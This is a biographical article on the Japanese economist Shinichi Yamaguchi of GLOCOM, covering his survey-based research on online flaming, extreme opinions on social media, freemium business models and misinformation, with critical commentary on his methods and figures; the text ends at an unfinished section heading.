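# Shinichi Yamaguchi: economist of online information at GLOCOM

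## Training at Keio and first studies at GLOCOM, to 2017

Shinichi Yamaguchi (山口真一) is a Japanese economist who studies how people behave on the internet and how companies earn money from things they give away. He works at the Center for Global Communications (GLOCOM), a research institute of the International University of Japan. Officials and journalists consult him largely because he brought survey figures to the study of online abuse, which others had mostly discussed through individual cases. His Nippon.com profile, *Yamaguchi Shin'ichi*, lists him on expert panels of the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications and online platforms.

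His main tool is econometrics, the use of statistical models to measure economic and social relationships in data. Suppose that men earn more than women and also post more abuse. High earners would then post more abuse on average than low earners, even if income played no part. A regression, the standard econometric model, estimates how strongly income is associated with posting abuse among people alike in sex, age and whatever else the researcher has recorded. Showing that income causes the abuse would need further argument. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Opening the Future of the Information Society*, describes using such methods to study how new technology affects behaviour, and wants the findings to reach policymakers and the public as well as other academics.

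Yamaguchi, born in 1986, earned his doctorate in economics at Keio University in 2015 and then joined GLOCOM. According to ICANNWiki's *GLOCOM*, the International University of Japan founded the institute on 1 April 1991 to study Japan's information society and train people for international social research.

Profiles differ on his first post at GLOCOM. In *YAMAGUCHI Shin'ichi*, he arrives as an associate professor. But *Yamaguchi Shinichi*, his entry in KAKEN, the national database of research grants, lists him as a lecturer from 2016 to 2019 and an associate professor only from 2021. His own CV in Yamaguchi (2024), *『炎上マネジメント』に関する研修*, the text of a lecture to lawyers, resolves most of the disagreement by dating the associate professorship from 2020. KAKEN takes past ranks from the years in which a researcher held a grant, and his entry has no grant for 2020, which would explain its later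 date. The first profile seems to have mistaken his later rank for the one he held on arrival.

### Mobile games and free content

The first grant, for 2016 and 2017, funded research on consumers of "free" products in the creative industries. Mobile games were the obvious example, since most use freemium, a business model in which the basic product is free and some users pay for extras. A publisher that pushes its paying players to spend more may earn more one month but lose those players by the next. Their departure can lead others to leave, because many games have network effects, meaning that each player gets more out of the game when more people play it.

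Yamaguchi worked on these problems with Hirohide Sakaguchi, Kotaro Iyanaga and Tatsuo Tanaka, the economist with whom he also wrote a book on online abuse. In 2016 the four published a paper on how the amount players pay relates to a game's long-term sales. Yamaguchi's Japanese-language KAKEN entry, *山口 真一*, also lists a conference paper they wrote that June on whether payment is associated with quitting. A 2017 article, with Sakaguchi as lead author, estimated network effects separately for different kinds of user.

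Their 2017 article in *The Review of Socionetwork Strategies* examined a worry in the older games business that mobile games were displacing console games in Japan. Economists call this a substitution effect, and sales totals are poor evidence for it. Console sales could fall while mobile games grow because a console is old or has had a weak year for new titles. Keen players may also buy both kinds of game, so people who play more on mobile may also play more on consoles, even if each hour on the phone replaces an hour on the console. Panel data, which follow the same people or products over time, help with this second problem because researchers can see how a person's console play changes when their mobile play does. Panel data analysis is among the keywords of Yamaguchi's grants.

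The same group then studied the question for music, video and books, where the free product may be a copy of the one on sale. They separated free goods licensed by the rights holder from unlicensed ones such as pirated copies. Either kind can replace a sale if the free copy is enough for the consumer, or lead to one if it introduces somebody to an artist or a series. The distinction matters for business and copyright policy because a record company decides how much music to release free but can only decide how hard to fight piracy, and an average across the two would guide neither decision. Yamaguchi presented the work in 2017 at the conference of the European Association for Research in Industrial Economics, with the phrase "official and informal" free goods in the title. It became a working paper in 2020 and a journal article in *SN Business & Economics* in 2023, by which time Hidetaka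 Oshima had joined as a fifth author.

### How many people take part in flaming

Flaming (*enjō*, 炎上, literally "going up in flames") is a burst of critical or abusive posts aimed at one person or organisation online. Yamaguchi and Tanaka published a book on it, *Netto enjō no kenkyū* (ネット炎上の研究, "A Study of Online Flaming"), in 2016. In the preface, available in the publisher's web magazine (Keiso Biblio 2016), they complain that earlier books described famous cases or taught companies how to stay out of trouble, usually by saying less. They thought that saying less was itself the damage, because moderate people withdraw, those who can stand the abuse remain, and online opinion becomes more extreme.

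The chapter *炎上参加者はどれくらいいるのか* (Keiso Biblio, 2016) is devoted to counting the people who join in flaming. It argues that if 20 or 30% of users had taken part, flaming would be close to a general human trait and society would have to live with much of it, whereas measures against it would make sense if the share was a few per cent or less.

In November 2014 they surveyed 19,992 people, drawn at random from the registered respondents of the research company MyVoice. The questionnaire described flaming as many people gathering to criticise and attack someone over something that person had posted, and respondents picked one of six statements. They excluded 31 people for whom they had no statistical weights, which left 19,961 answers.

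| Experience of flaming | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Never heard of it | 7.07% |
| Heard of it in the news, never saw the posts | 71.36% |
| Saw the posts once | 3.27% |
| Saw the posts several times | 16.79% |
| Posted once | 0.48% |
| Posted more than once | 1.03% |

The last two rows make 1.5%, or about 300 people. The authors give a standard error of 0.086 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 1.37 to 1.65%. (That is really the 90% interval. The 95% one runs from about 1.34 to 1.68%, and nothing hangs on the difference.)

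The 1.5% covers anyone who had ever posted. Tanaka and Yamaguchi then corrected for the make-up of the sample and counted only those who were still active, which lowered the figure to 0.5% of internet users. These corrections cut the figure by two thirds, so the result depends far more on them than on sampling error.

How many people is that for a single incident? Yamaguchi (2021), in *わが国における誹謗中傷・フェイクニュースの実態と社会的対処*, a presentation to a study group of the communications ministry, took the 0.5% as the share who had joined in during the past year and set beside it an estimate of 0.0015% per incident, one user in 70,000. The two figures hang together like this:

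share per incident = (share taking part in a year × incidents joined per participant) ÷ incidents in the year

If 0.5% of 10 million internet users join in flaming at least once a year, that is 50,000 people. Yamaguchi (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Actual Examples of "Flaming" and Participants' Characteristics*, put the number of incidents at about 200 a year. If each participant joined just one, the average incident would draw 250 people, or 0.0025% of users. Yamaguchi's figure of 0.0015%, or 150 people, would require about 333 incidents, which is compatible with the book's "several hundred" a year. But each participant joined at least one incident, and if they joined two on average, the average incident would draw twice as many people.

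The number of incidents matters just as much, and it depends on what is counted as an incident. In the lecture to lawyers, Yamaguchi cited the Digital Crisis Research Institute's count of 1,570 for 2022. Dividing the old 0.5% by that count gives 0.0003%, even if people behave as before. His own estimate in the lecture was close to this, at one user in 400,000, though it covered only people who post negatively on X (formerly Twitter). Such an average also does not distinguish a small row from an incident that the whole country hears about.

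The book gives another very small figure that is easy to confuse with these. Tanaka and Yamaguchi write that most participants only mutter a sentence or so, and that a few thousandths of one per cent of users attack the target directly, where the target will see it.

All of the survey figures are self-reported. Some people will have kept quiet out of embarrassment, and others may not have recognised their own conduct in the question. Yamaguchi told the ministry in 2021 that many people who write abuse do not notice that they are doing so, which counts against his earlier estimate. The question also covered only attacks on a person over something that person had posted, so a respondent who had joined a pile-on against a company's advertisement could truthfully have answered no. But anyone who had once added a mild criticism to a flood of worse ones would count as a participant, so 0.5% is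 too high as a measure of abusers.

The chapter anticipates part of this objection by discussing whether respondents answer truthfully and whether the company's panel is typical of internet users. It also gives a second estimate, based on Twitter posts about particular incidents, that nearly matches the first. This estimate is the better reply because it doesn't rely on participants admitting what they did. It still has errors, since one person may run many accounts and flaming also happened elsewhere, though Twitter was the main site. The exact figure is therefore uncertain. The claim that participants are a small minority is much harder to dispute, because even if the survey missed four out of every five participants, the yearly share would be 2.5%.

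Tanaka (2016), in *How much Internet flaming discourages public speeches*, estimated that 15 to 20% of social media users hold back in what they say online because of flaming, compared with fewer than 1% of internet users who take part in it.

### Who joins, and why

The 2015 paper also found that men, people with higher incomes and people with children were more likely to take part, as were people who had had unpleasant experiences online and those who thought it acceptable to attack others there. Education and hours spent online made no significant difference. These results did not fit the popular picture of the participant as a poor, badly educated man who spends all his time online. Yamaguchi wrote in the Japanese abstract that earlier writers who treated participants as fools or as people at the bottom of society were out of line with the data. He later told the lawyers that 31% of participants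 ranked at the level of supervisor or section chief or above at work. In his 2021 presentation, he gave the share among non-participants as 18%.

This seems at odds with another part of the book, where Tanaka and Yamaguchi call flaming the work of exceptional people and describe the attackers as rather peculiar, with poor communication skills. Both descriptions can be right if the earlier one covers everyone who has ever posted and this one covers only the tiny group that attacks the target directly. But the evidence for this second description is weaker, because it comes from a handful of cases that Tanaka and Yamaguchi picked out, while the first comes from a regression on thousands of answers.

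They aimed their remedy at the tiny group. In the chapter on it, in Keiso Biblio's *サロン型 SNS* (2016), they accepted that even the most persistent attacker has the same freedom of speech as everybody else. They objected to social networks giving every user the power to force a conversation on somebody who cannot end it. If a blogger blocks one account, the attacker will open another. They proposed a "salon" network, where anyone could read but only members could write, and more than half of their survey respondents liked the idea. They rejected a real-name rule and reliance on defamation suits as weak measures with serious side effects, and asked the government to teach about flaming in lessons on internet use. They were also fairly hopeful, because society had eventually limited the abuse of military power by mercenaries at the end of the Middle Ages and of economic power by companies in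 early industrialisation. They saw flaming as the early abuse of a new power to publish. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't indicate how long it will take to limit flaming.

Yamaguchi then asked participants in flaming why they had joined in. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaming Participants' Motives*, a 2016 conference paper, he found that about 60 to 70% had acted from a sense of justice and only about 20% for enjoyment. The justice group joined more incidents and wrote more in each. People who believed that flaming does society good took part in about 1.35 more incidents than others and wrote about 4.07 more posts per incident. This is an association, and the causation could run in either direction, because people who have posted a lot have reason to decide that it was worthwhile. Yamaguchi published a journal article on the same question in *InfoCom Review* in 2017.

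Motives are harder to survey than actions, because few people will admit to a researcher that they hurt a stranger for fun. Yamaguchi does not think the answers reflect well on the respondents. By justice he means each person's private idea of right and wrong, and he compares the result to lynching. Other researchers have put more emphasis on fun as a motive. In *ネット炎上を生み出すメディア環境と炎上参加者の特徴の研究*, a doctoral thesis at Chuo University, Yoshino (2018) describes two sides of flaming, "festival" and "sanction".

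The data for the 2017 article came from a 2016 GLOCOM survey of 40,504 people, of whom 145 had posted about one incident, the "ice case" affair (named after a shop's ice-cream freezer). With so few people, a share of 65% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which still leaves justice well ahead of enjoyment. The 145 are also 0.36% of everyone surveyed, or one person in 280. At the earlier average of one in 70,000, the survey would be expected to include one participant at most. Faulty memory may account for some of the gap, and the affair was presumably much bigger than most. But big incidents do the most harm, and for those one in 70,000 looks far too low.

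## Books and studies on extreme opinion and the online economy, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, Yamaguchi published four books of his own, mostly for general readers. Two are mainly about business and two about public debate. In a note on a later book, *Public Opinion Is Created by Online Firestorms*, Yamaguchi (2026) described such writing as part of a researcher's job, because society cannot overcome its online problems until someone explains how they arise.

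### Word of mouth and free services

Asahi Shimbun Publications published *Enjō to kuchikomi no keizaigaku* (炎上とクチコミの経済学, "The Economics of Flaming and Word of Mouth") in June 2018. The National Diet Library catalogues it as a guide to using social media effectively, which presents data on flaming and word of mouth and then gives advice on preventing and handling flaming. Word of mouth (*kuchikomi*) here means the reviews and recommendations that consumers share, mostly online. The two subjects belong together because a company that stays quiet online avoids some trouble but also loses the customers that word of mouth would have brought.

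Yamaguchi, Sakaguchi and Iyanaga (2018), in *The Boosting Effect of E-WOM on Macro-level Consumption*, modelled consumer behaviour in several industries to estimate how much reviews on review sites and online shops add to consumption in the whole economy. This is harder than estimating what a good review does for one restaurant, because the restaurant may gain diners who would otherwise have eaten next door, which leaves total consumption unchanged.

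In his lecture to lawyers, Yamaguchi put the effect of online word of mouth at 1.5 trillion yen a year, which is about 12,000 yen per person, or roughly half a per cent of Japanese household consumption. The figure comes from a research project he has run with Google's Japanese company since 2015. Google has an obvious interest in a high number, so an independent estimate would be useful. As an example of harm, he cited a finding by the Digital Crisis Research Institute that after a flaming incident, 43.2% of people avoid the company's products or switch to a competitor. The company loses business when customers switch, but most of their money stays in the economy.

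Yamaguchi mostly advises companies to respond quickly and honestly. He compared two food makers whose customers had posted pictures of insects in their products. Before checking, the noodle maker Maruka Foods said contamination was unthinkable. It also tried to have the post removed, but other users had already saved it. The chocolate maker Tirol-Choco replied at once with a link to an outside explanation, and the controversy soon died down.

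Soshisha published the second business book, *Naze, sore wa mōkaru no ka* (なぜ、それは儲かるのか, "Why Does That Make Money?"), in 2020. Its claim, stated in the subtitle, is that the strongest business model combines free goods, social features and price discrimination, and applies data to all of them. Price discrimination means charging customers different amounts according to what each is willing to pay.

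An invented example shows why the combination works. Suppose a mobile game has 1,000 players, of whom 900 will pay nothing, 80 will pay up to 500 yen and 20 up to 10,000 yen. At a fixed price of 500 yen the publisher earns 50,000 yen, and at 10,000 yen it earns 200,000. If it gives the game away and sells extras at both prices, it earns 240,000 yen and keeps the other 900 players, who play with the paying ones and may recommend the game to friends. The publisher can use data to help work out which 20 players want the expensive extras.

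The evidence comes from his research on free goods. KAKEN lists the book under his 2018–2019 grant on "free" business models, together with a paper he wrote with Tanaka and Iyanaga on two strategies for freemium companies. The same grant supported *How do people value data utilization?*, a 2020 article in *Technology in Society* by Yamaguchi, Oshima, Hiroaki Saso and Shihoko Aoki. An earlier conference paper by three of the four estimated what people would pay in connection with platform companies' collection and use of data.

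Such a thing has no market price, so they used contingent valuation, which means describing a hypothetical change to people and asking what they would pay for it. In a common version, each respondent sees one price and answers yes or no, and the price varies between respondents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% would pay 100 yen a month to stop a platform from using their data, 30% would pay 300 yen and 10% would pay 500 yen. Then 30% value the change at between 100 and 299 yen, 20% at between 300 and 499 yen, and 10% at 500 yen or more. Taking the lowest value in each band gives an average of at least 140 yen per person.

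The weakness of the method is that nobody actually has to pay. The wording also strongly affects the results. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to obtain it, so estimates tend to be higher when the survey question assumes that users already own their data than when users are asked to buy their privacy back.

Yamaguchi has also estimated the consumer surplus from free social media, which is the difference between what it is worth to users and what they pay for it. GDP does not include this surplus. In his 2022 book he put it at between 15.68 and 18.3 trillion yen, equal to 3.20 to 3.74% of nominal GDP. That is more than ten times his figure for word of mouth, but the two can't meaningfully be added together because the word-of-mouth figure measures spending rather than satisfaction.

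### The "extreme people"

In 2020, Kobunsha published Yamaguchi's *Seigi o furikazasu "kyokutan na hito" no shōtai* (正義を振りかざす「極端な人」の正体), roughly "Who the 'Extreme People' Brandishing Justice Really Are". Yamaguchi argues that these people are few, that many of them are respectable, and that they believe they are in the right. He says the internet makes their views far more prominent than their numbers would suggest. His evidence comes largely from his own work on who joins in flaming and why.

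The loudness comes mostly from repetition. Yamaguchi told the lawyers that most participants in flaming post one to three times about an incident, while a few per cent post 50 times or more and together write more than everybody else. For example, if 96 out of 100 participants post twice each and the other four post 50 times each, those four write 200 of the 392 posts, or 51%. Somebody who reads the posts without checking how many people wrote them will badly misjudge the mood. He also mentioned a defendant who had used more than 200 accounts to abuse one science writer.

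All this concerns flaming, where people gather to attack. Yamaguchi needed a different study to test whether ordinary political discussion online has the same bias.

### The three-country study

In *Why are there so many extreme opinions online?*, published online in *Online Information Review* in 2022, Yamaguchi tested whether people with extreme opinions post more on social media than people with moderate ones. He used 5,095 questionnaires from online surveys in Japan, South Korea and the United States, with the largest sample in Japan. He asked about the increase in foreigners in all three countries, and also about amending the constitution in Japan. The conference version, *Why are there so many extreme opinions on social media?* (2020), was based on 5,986 questionnaires.

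He measured how extreme each respondent's opinion was on each topic separately. Someone wholly in favour of admitting more foreigners therefore counts as equally extreme as someone wholly against it, and either may hold moderate opinions on everything else.

Most people post nothing about a given political topic, which is awkward for an ordinary regression. It would fit a straight line through a great heap of zeros and tend to understate how steeply posting rises among those who do post. Yamaguchi used a Tobit model, which assumes that everybody has an underlying inclination to post and that it becomes visible only above zero. In outline:

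inclination = a + b × extremity + c × other characteristics + chance

posts = inclination if it is above zero, otherwise 0

If b is positive, people with more extreme opinions post more than others with the same characteristics. The model assumes that the same factors determine whether a person posts at all and how much they post. That may be wrong here, since fear of abuse could stop someone from ever starting but matter little to a person who already posts every day.

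The effect was positive in all three countries and for both topics. The working paper *Why Are There So Many Extreme Opinions Online?* (Yamaguchi, 2020) gives its size for the question about foreigners as an elasticity, the percentage change in posts that goes with a 1% change in extremity. The elasticity was 0.447 in Japan, 0.454 in South Korea and 0.788 in the United States. A person whose extremity score is 10% higher would post about 4.5% more in Japan or South Korea and about 8% more in the United States.

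These effects are smaller than the study's reputation might suggest. In an invented population where 50% of people have an extremity score of 1, 35% a score of 2 and 15% a score of 3, the most extreme 15% would write about 20% of the posts if posting rose with extremity at the Japanese rate, and about 24% at the American rate. Although this calculation applies the elasticities to much larger changes than they describe, it suggests that extremity alone gives the most extreme people a disproportionate share of the posts, but not a majority.

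The opinions people see online are probably more lopsided than this. A regression compares people who are otherwise alike, but people with extreme opinions may also care more about politics or spend more time on social media, and readers see the extra posts that result. A few people also post constantly and can fill a discussion by themselves, and an average effect reveals little about them.

Yamaguchi also concluded that extremity matters more when interest in the topic is higher. In the working paper, he had said this of more "sensitive" topics. He based this on only four combinations of country and topic (one topic in three countries and a second in Japan), and the United States differs from Japan in many ways besides how people feel about immigration. The general finding has stronger support, since *Social Media as Public Opinion*, a study of the 2016 Korean Media Panel Survey, also found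 that people with more extreme ideologies liked, commented and shared more.

### Why online opinion differs from public opinion

*Sōsharu media kaitai zensho* (ソーシャルメディア解体全書, "Dismantling Social Media"), which Keiso Shobo published in 2022, is the most comprehensive of the four books. In 368 pages, Yamaguchi covers extreme opinion, false information, flaming and the economic value of social media, then turns to remedies. He also updates some of his earlier findings. Heavy media use now appears among the traits of people who join in flaming, though it did not in his 2015 paper.

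His explanation of extreme opinion starts from the difference between polls, which include people who would never have raised the subject, and social media, which contain only the views people chose to volunteer. Many of the people polled turn out to have mild opinions. One of the book's charts compares the distribution of Japanese opinion on constitutional amendment with the distribution of posts about it. Kanemaru and Yanagawa (2023), in *Policy-Making Mechanisms in the Age of Social Media*, reproduce the chart in their account of a forum where Yamaguchi warned against mistaking social media for public opinion. They conclude that governments should make more use of polls and set up places for constructive discussion that include experts.

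Tanihara and Odanaka (2024), in *Japan's Twitter Sphere does not Reflect Public Opinions*, collected 335,820 tweets that mentioned the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling party, on the day before the 2021 general election. They classified 1,500 by hand and trained a language model, BERT, to classify the rest. It labelled 52.4% as against the party, 28.6% as neutral and 18.9% as in favour, but the LDP won the election. This supports Yamaguchi's warning, though the comparison is rough, because a tweet against the government may be moderate and people complain about governments they go on to vote for.

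In the same study, tweets in favour of the LDP received 9.5 retweets on average, against 4.3 for those opposed, though a few very popular tweets pulled the averages up. About 69% of the original tweets received no retweets. What people post therefore differs from what other people see, and Yamaguchi's model covers only what people post.

*The Internet, Media, and Public Opinion in Japan*, an essay on Nippon.com, describes online opinion as "neither extreme nor exceptional" and as a reflection of broad movements in society. Others see online opinion as a distortion, and both views can be partly right. A handful of people may write most of the posts about immigration while many others share the underlying worry in a milder form. A politician who dismissed the posts because so few people wrote them would then miss that wider worry.

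Yamaguchi is still hopeful. In the 2022 book he returns to the comparison with industrialisation, this time citing its child labour and air pollution, which people gradually reduced. He also credits flaming with giving consumers a voice against companies that behave badly.

### Does social media make people more extreme?

Strong opinions may lead people to post, but posting may also strengthen their opinions. The three-country study cannot separate the two effects because it surveyed each person only once. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) suggest one way that posting could encourage more posting. Platforms show authors how many people liked a post but seldom how many disliked it. If 50 readers liked a harsh post and 500 disliked it, its author might see only the 50 likes.

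The study also cannot explain why moderate people keep quiet. Yamaguchi has said that they fear attack by extreme users, and Tanaka's estimate of the number of people silenced by flaming gives this some support. But many moderates may not care enough about the subject to post, and both kinds of silence appear in the data as zero posts.

Researchers disagree on whether social media polarise opinion, or push people towards opposite ends. Tanihara and Odanaka cite a systematic review which concluded that they generally do, and a survey of 100,000 people in Japan in which Tanaka and Hamaya found that Facebook, Twitter and blogs did not contribute to polarisation. By contrast, Tsuji and Saito, in *ネット利用による意見・態度の〈分極化〉を検証する*, found a significant polarising effect in a Japanese web survey from November 2017. They looked for a wider spread of answers because the average may not move if supporters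 and opponents of a policy both harden their views.

Some of the disagreement may come from averaging over very different people. In *調査データからみるネット利用の極性化効果*, slides for a study group on platform services, Tsuji (2023) presents a theory by the American researchers Bennett and Iyengar. In this theory, the internet first widens the gap in political interest and knowledge, then polarises those who have the most of both. A survey of the whole population could easily miss this effect. If the people who become polarised are also the ones who post, online debate would become more extreme while most citizens' views changed little.

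Yamaguchi designed his next project to address the problem of cause and effect with panel data. Under a grant that ran from April 2021 to March 2025, he set out to combine repeated surveys of several thousand people with records of what they used on computers, phones and television, which could show whether media use or opinions changed first. According to KAKEN's report for the 2023 fiscal year, he had completed all three rounds of the survey and was organizing the data.

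## Research on false information and generative AI, 2020 to 2026

Yamaguchi began studying false information before the pandemic and published an article on fake news in 2019. GLOCOM surveyed the public about fake news in the 2019 fiscal year. Many false claims then spread about COVID-19, and he built much of his research from 2020 on around them. By early 2023 he was also warning about generative AI, software that makes text, images and video on request.

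Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is spread to deceive. Japanese researchers usually combine the two in one term (偽・誤情報). Surveys can rarely separate them, because someone may post a claim knowing it is false and a reader may then repeat it believing it is true.

Media and information literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information. Yamaguchi's surveys measure media literacy and information literacy separately. Media literacy is the ability to interpret media and their messages. Information literacy is closer to reading comprehension and includes the ability to tell which sentences contain the writer's opinion and what follows for certain from a text.

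### Who recognises false claims

In September 2020 GLOCOM asked 5,991 people about 20 false stories that fact-checkers had examined earlier that year, ten on COVID-19 and ten on Japanese politics. One was that anyone who could hold a deep breath for ten seconds was free of the virus, which the Aichi prefectural police repeated on their official Twitter account. About five in six respondents had seen at least one of the stories because GLOCOM sought out such people. It then weighted the answers to match the population.

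GLOCOM has since run similar surveys for Innovation Nippon, its project with Google's Japanese company. The figures below come from two presentations by Yamaguchi, one to the communications ministry in 2021 and *偽・誤情報の現状とこれから求められる対策* (2023), and from GLOCOM's *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (2024).

| Survey | False claims used | Had seen at least one | Recognised them as false |
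| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | 20, on COVID-19 and politics | 51.7% | COVID-19 58.9%, politics 18.8% |
| Innovation Nippon 2021 | 12, on COVID-19 vaccines and politics | 40.4% | vaccines 43.4%, politics 20.3% |
| February 2024 | 15, on several subjects | 37.0% | 14.5% |

GLOCOM concludes that recognition of false information has hardly changed since 2019. But the surveys are weak evidence of a trend because each used different claims, and some claims are much easier to recognize as false than others. Yamaguchi gave two reasons why recognition was high for COVID-19 claims in 2020: many of the stories were dubious, and the mass media had widely reported the corrections. He took the media coverage as evidence that fact-checking works, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the corrections.

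The 2020 survey also found a small group of "super-spreaders", who had unknowingly passed a false story to at least 100 friends and relatives or to at least 10,000 people on social media. They made up at most 1% of people but accounted for about 95% of the spread. This resembles his finding that a few people write most of the posts in a flaming incident. But he counted every follower as a person reached, though many followers never see a given post, so the 95% partly reflects how unevenly followers are distributed. The super-spreaders tended to change their minds when they saw corrections on social media.

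### Who passes them on

Yamaguchi's closest collaborator on false information has been Tsukasa Tanihara, who teaches at Ritsumeikan University and is a visiting researcher at GLOCOM. In *Relationship between misinformation spreading behaviour and true/false judgments and literacy* (2023), they tested whether people who believe a false claim are more likely to spread it, and whether people with lower literacy are too. They used real claims about vaccines and politics, and their data appear to come from the Innovation Nippon 2021 survey, which they also wrote up. One of the survey's published tables on vaccine information covers 5,569 people.

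Because a person either passes a claim on or doesn't, they used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In outline:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × belief + c × literacy + d × other characteristics

Here p is the probability that someone spreads a particular claim. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the values on the right.

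The results supported both hypotheses, for social media and for direct conversation. People who believed a vaccine falsehood were 20.7 percentage points more likely to spread it than people who knew it was false. The gap between people with the highest and lowest media literacy was larger, at about 27 points, but it compares the two ends of the scale.

These are correlations. Believing a story can lead people to repeat it, but repeating it may also strengthen the belief. People who admit spreading a falsehood may also prefer to say they believed it at the time. The literacy result might partly reflect general caution, which a media literacy course wouldn't necessarily teach.

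For the 2024 report, GLOCOM screened 20,000 people aged 15 to 69 and then questioned 5,000 of them. Of the 5,000, 3,700 had seen at least one of the 15 claims, twice as many as in an ordinary sample of that size. Respondents who had seen a claim believed it in 51.5% of cases, rejected it in 14.5% and passed it on in 17.3%. Conversation with family, friends and acquaintances accounted for 48.1% of this spreading, and sharing or reposting on social media for 27.0%, so a count of reposts would miss much of it.

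Yamaguchi wrote that report with five colleagues, including Tomoaki Watanabe, GLOCOM's head of research, and Hidetaka Oshima, a visiting researcher there who has also worked with Yamaguchi on data privacy and free goods. All six, with Eri Inoue, then published *An analysis of literacy differences related to the identification and dissemination of misinformation in Japan*, which KAKEN lists as a 2025 article in *Global Knowledge, Memory and Communication*. The article appears to use the same survey, given the shared subject and authors.

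In the report's regressions, people with higher media literacy, information literacy and critical-thinking scores were less likely to spread false claims, with the strongest link for media literacy. None of the three was significantly related to recognising the claims as false. Apparently people who are bad at spotting falsehoods can still be careful about what they repeat. The lack of a link with recognition conflicts with the 2020 survey, in which people with high information literacy were much better at recognising false stories, especially those about COVID-19. The difference may lie in the claims, since careful reading helps with an obviously implausible story but much less with an invented quotation from a politician.

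People who rated their own critical thinking highly recognised fewer falsehoods and spread more. Overconfidence would explain this. Yamaguchi (2024), *偽・誤情報問題の現状と有効な対策*, another ministry presentation, cites American research with a similar result and advises teachers not to give pupils the impression that they are now safe. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Publication of the Results of Survey on ICT Literacy* (2026) similarly found that 80.6% of respondents thought they might come across false or misleading content online but only 56.4% thought they might be taken in by it. The ministry suggested that knowing about cognitive biases isn't enough, and that people judge more carefully when they realise the biases can affect them too.

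In the 2024 survey, people who searched for the origin of an image or followed links to check a source were better at recognising false claims, though only 6.7% and 9.3% did so, respectively. Those who read other people's reactions on social media were worse at it. Under 9% of people who had received some instruction about online information said they never check anything, compared with more than 30% of the others. The courses may have taught them to check, or careful people may be more willing to take courses.

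People who judged a claim false were more likely to pass it on than people who were undecided, and users of fact-checking sites also spread more. Some of this spreading may be useful, because GLOCOM counted any way of telling someone else about a claim, which would include mentioning it as a warning.

### Do fact-checks change minds?

GLOCOM's 2024 study used an experiment to help isolate the effect of fact-checks. GLOCOM showed participants a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines and divided those who failed to identify it as false into four groups. Three groups read a fact-check, from the government, BuzzFeed or a mass-media company respectively, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then judged the claim again.

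After reading, 49.7% of the government group judged the claim correctly, as did 53.9% of the BuzzFeed group and 58.8% of the mass-media group. GLOCOM describes this as about half of them changing their minds. The effect of the article is the difference between these figures and the result for the group that read nothing, so it would be smaller than the figures if some of that group also changed their answers when asked again. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment can't show whether they still rejected the claim a month later.

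Tanihara and Yamaguchi (2023), in *Literacy is necessary to understand Fact-Checking*, ran an earlier online survey experiment in which people judged real-world false claims before and after seeing a fact-check. Many still believed the claim afterward. Information literacy was important for reaching the right answer, and fact-checks of COVID-19 claims worked better on a government website than on social media. Tanihara and Yamaguchi warned that spreading fact-checks indiscriminately on social media might backfire with readers who lack the literacy to understand them.

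The two studies provide weaker evidence about literacy than about fact-checks, because researchers can choose which fact-checks people read but can't control their literacy. People with higher literacy may be more open to correction for other reasons. The studies' findings about the government don't necessarily conflict. It did better than social media in a comparison of places where people might read a fact-check, and worse than the press in a comparison of organisations that might write one.

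Yamaguchi has also studied fact-checks outside experiments. When news broke in March 2021 that Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga had been vaccinated, a rumour spread that the injection was fake. On the first day, 95% of tweets about the rumour supported it. After a fact-check appeared, 99.79% helped spread the correction. This change may simply mean that the people who posted the rumour fell silent while others took over. In the 2023 presentation, Yamaguchi argues only that a fact-check changes who is speaking, which makes someone with moderate views who looks the matter up more likely to find accurate information.

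### Loosely attached voters

In his 2025 essay for Keio, Yamaguchi wrote that his research shows misinformation can "easily change the minds of the fluid support base", which he describes as the majority, and so potentially affect elections. He appears to be relying on GLOCOM's fiscal 2019 survey, which he has also used to make the same argument in his 2022 book and several talks.

The survey used two false claims that had circulated. One was that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had told parliament that raising taxes on the rich was a ridiculous policy. The other was that Renho, an opposition politician, had opposed a 2004 revision of the child abuse prevention law. The first claim had 4,297 believers and the second had 4,615, including people who first met the claim in the questionnaire. The researchers calculated what share of each group had lowered their support for the politician. A fair number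 had, and people who had only "somewhat" supported the politician were more likely to do so than firm supporters.

These shares measure how many people changed their views, but not by how much. They also exclude everyone who saw a claim and rejected it, so they overstate the effect on the whole audience. Yamaguchi calls the study an experiment, but it compares weak with firm supporters among people who believed a claim, rather than comparing people who saw a claim with similar people who didn't.

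An effect on an election is harder still to establish. Suppose one voter in ten sees a false claim, half of those believe it, and a fifth of the believers lower their support. That is 1% of voters, and some of them will still vote as before. Yamaguchi has said that changing the minds of 5 to 10% of people can produce an entirely different political situation. In a close race 1% can be enough, but false claims about the other side may offset part of the effect. The study makes an effect on elections plausible but doesn't show that one has happened, and "easily" is stronger than the evidence supports.

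After the 2025 upper house election, he went further in a discussion in Dentsu-ho, the magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. He said it had become clear that people's main source of information significantly influenced their vote in the proportional section. That is hard to establish from a survey, because voters also choose sources that suit their politics.

### Google's part in the research

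Google Japan also helps fund the research. Yamaguchi and Tanihara thank the company and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public body that awards research grants, for supporting their 2023 article. In his November 2024 presentation, Yamaguchi credits Google Japan and three public sources of funding.

Google owns a search engine and YouTube, so it has an interest in which remedies researchers recommend. Some of the advice in GLOCOM's 2024 report would suit the company well. GLOCOM calls for better education, more fact-checking and easier image searches, and cites Google's Chrome browser as an example of how to make image searches easier. Less flatteringly for Google, GLOCOM also notes that the company's display of fact-checks in search results had no Japanese partner organisation as of February 2024.

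The funding is more likely to affect the choice of research questions than the survey answers. A project on how users judge false claims will tend to produce advice for users, while one on how recommendation systems select posts might produce more advice for platforms. The second kind of research would need platform data, and Yamaguchi has asked platforms to give researchers more data. The funding doesn't make the survey answers wrong, and GLOCOM publishes its sample sizes and methods.

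### Fujio Toriumi and "information health"

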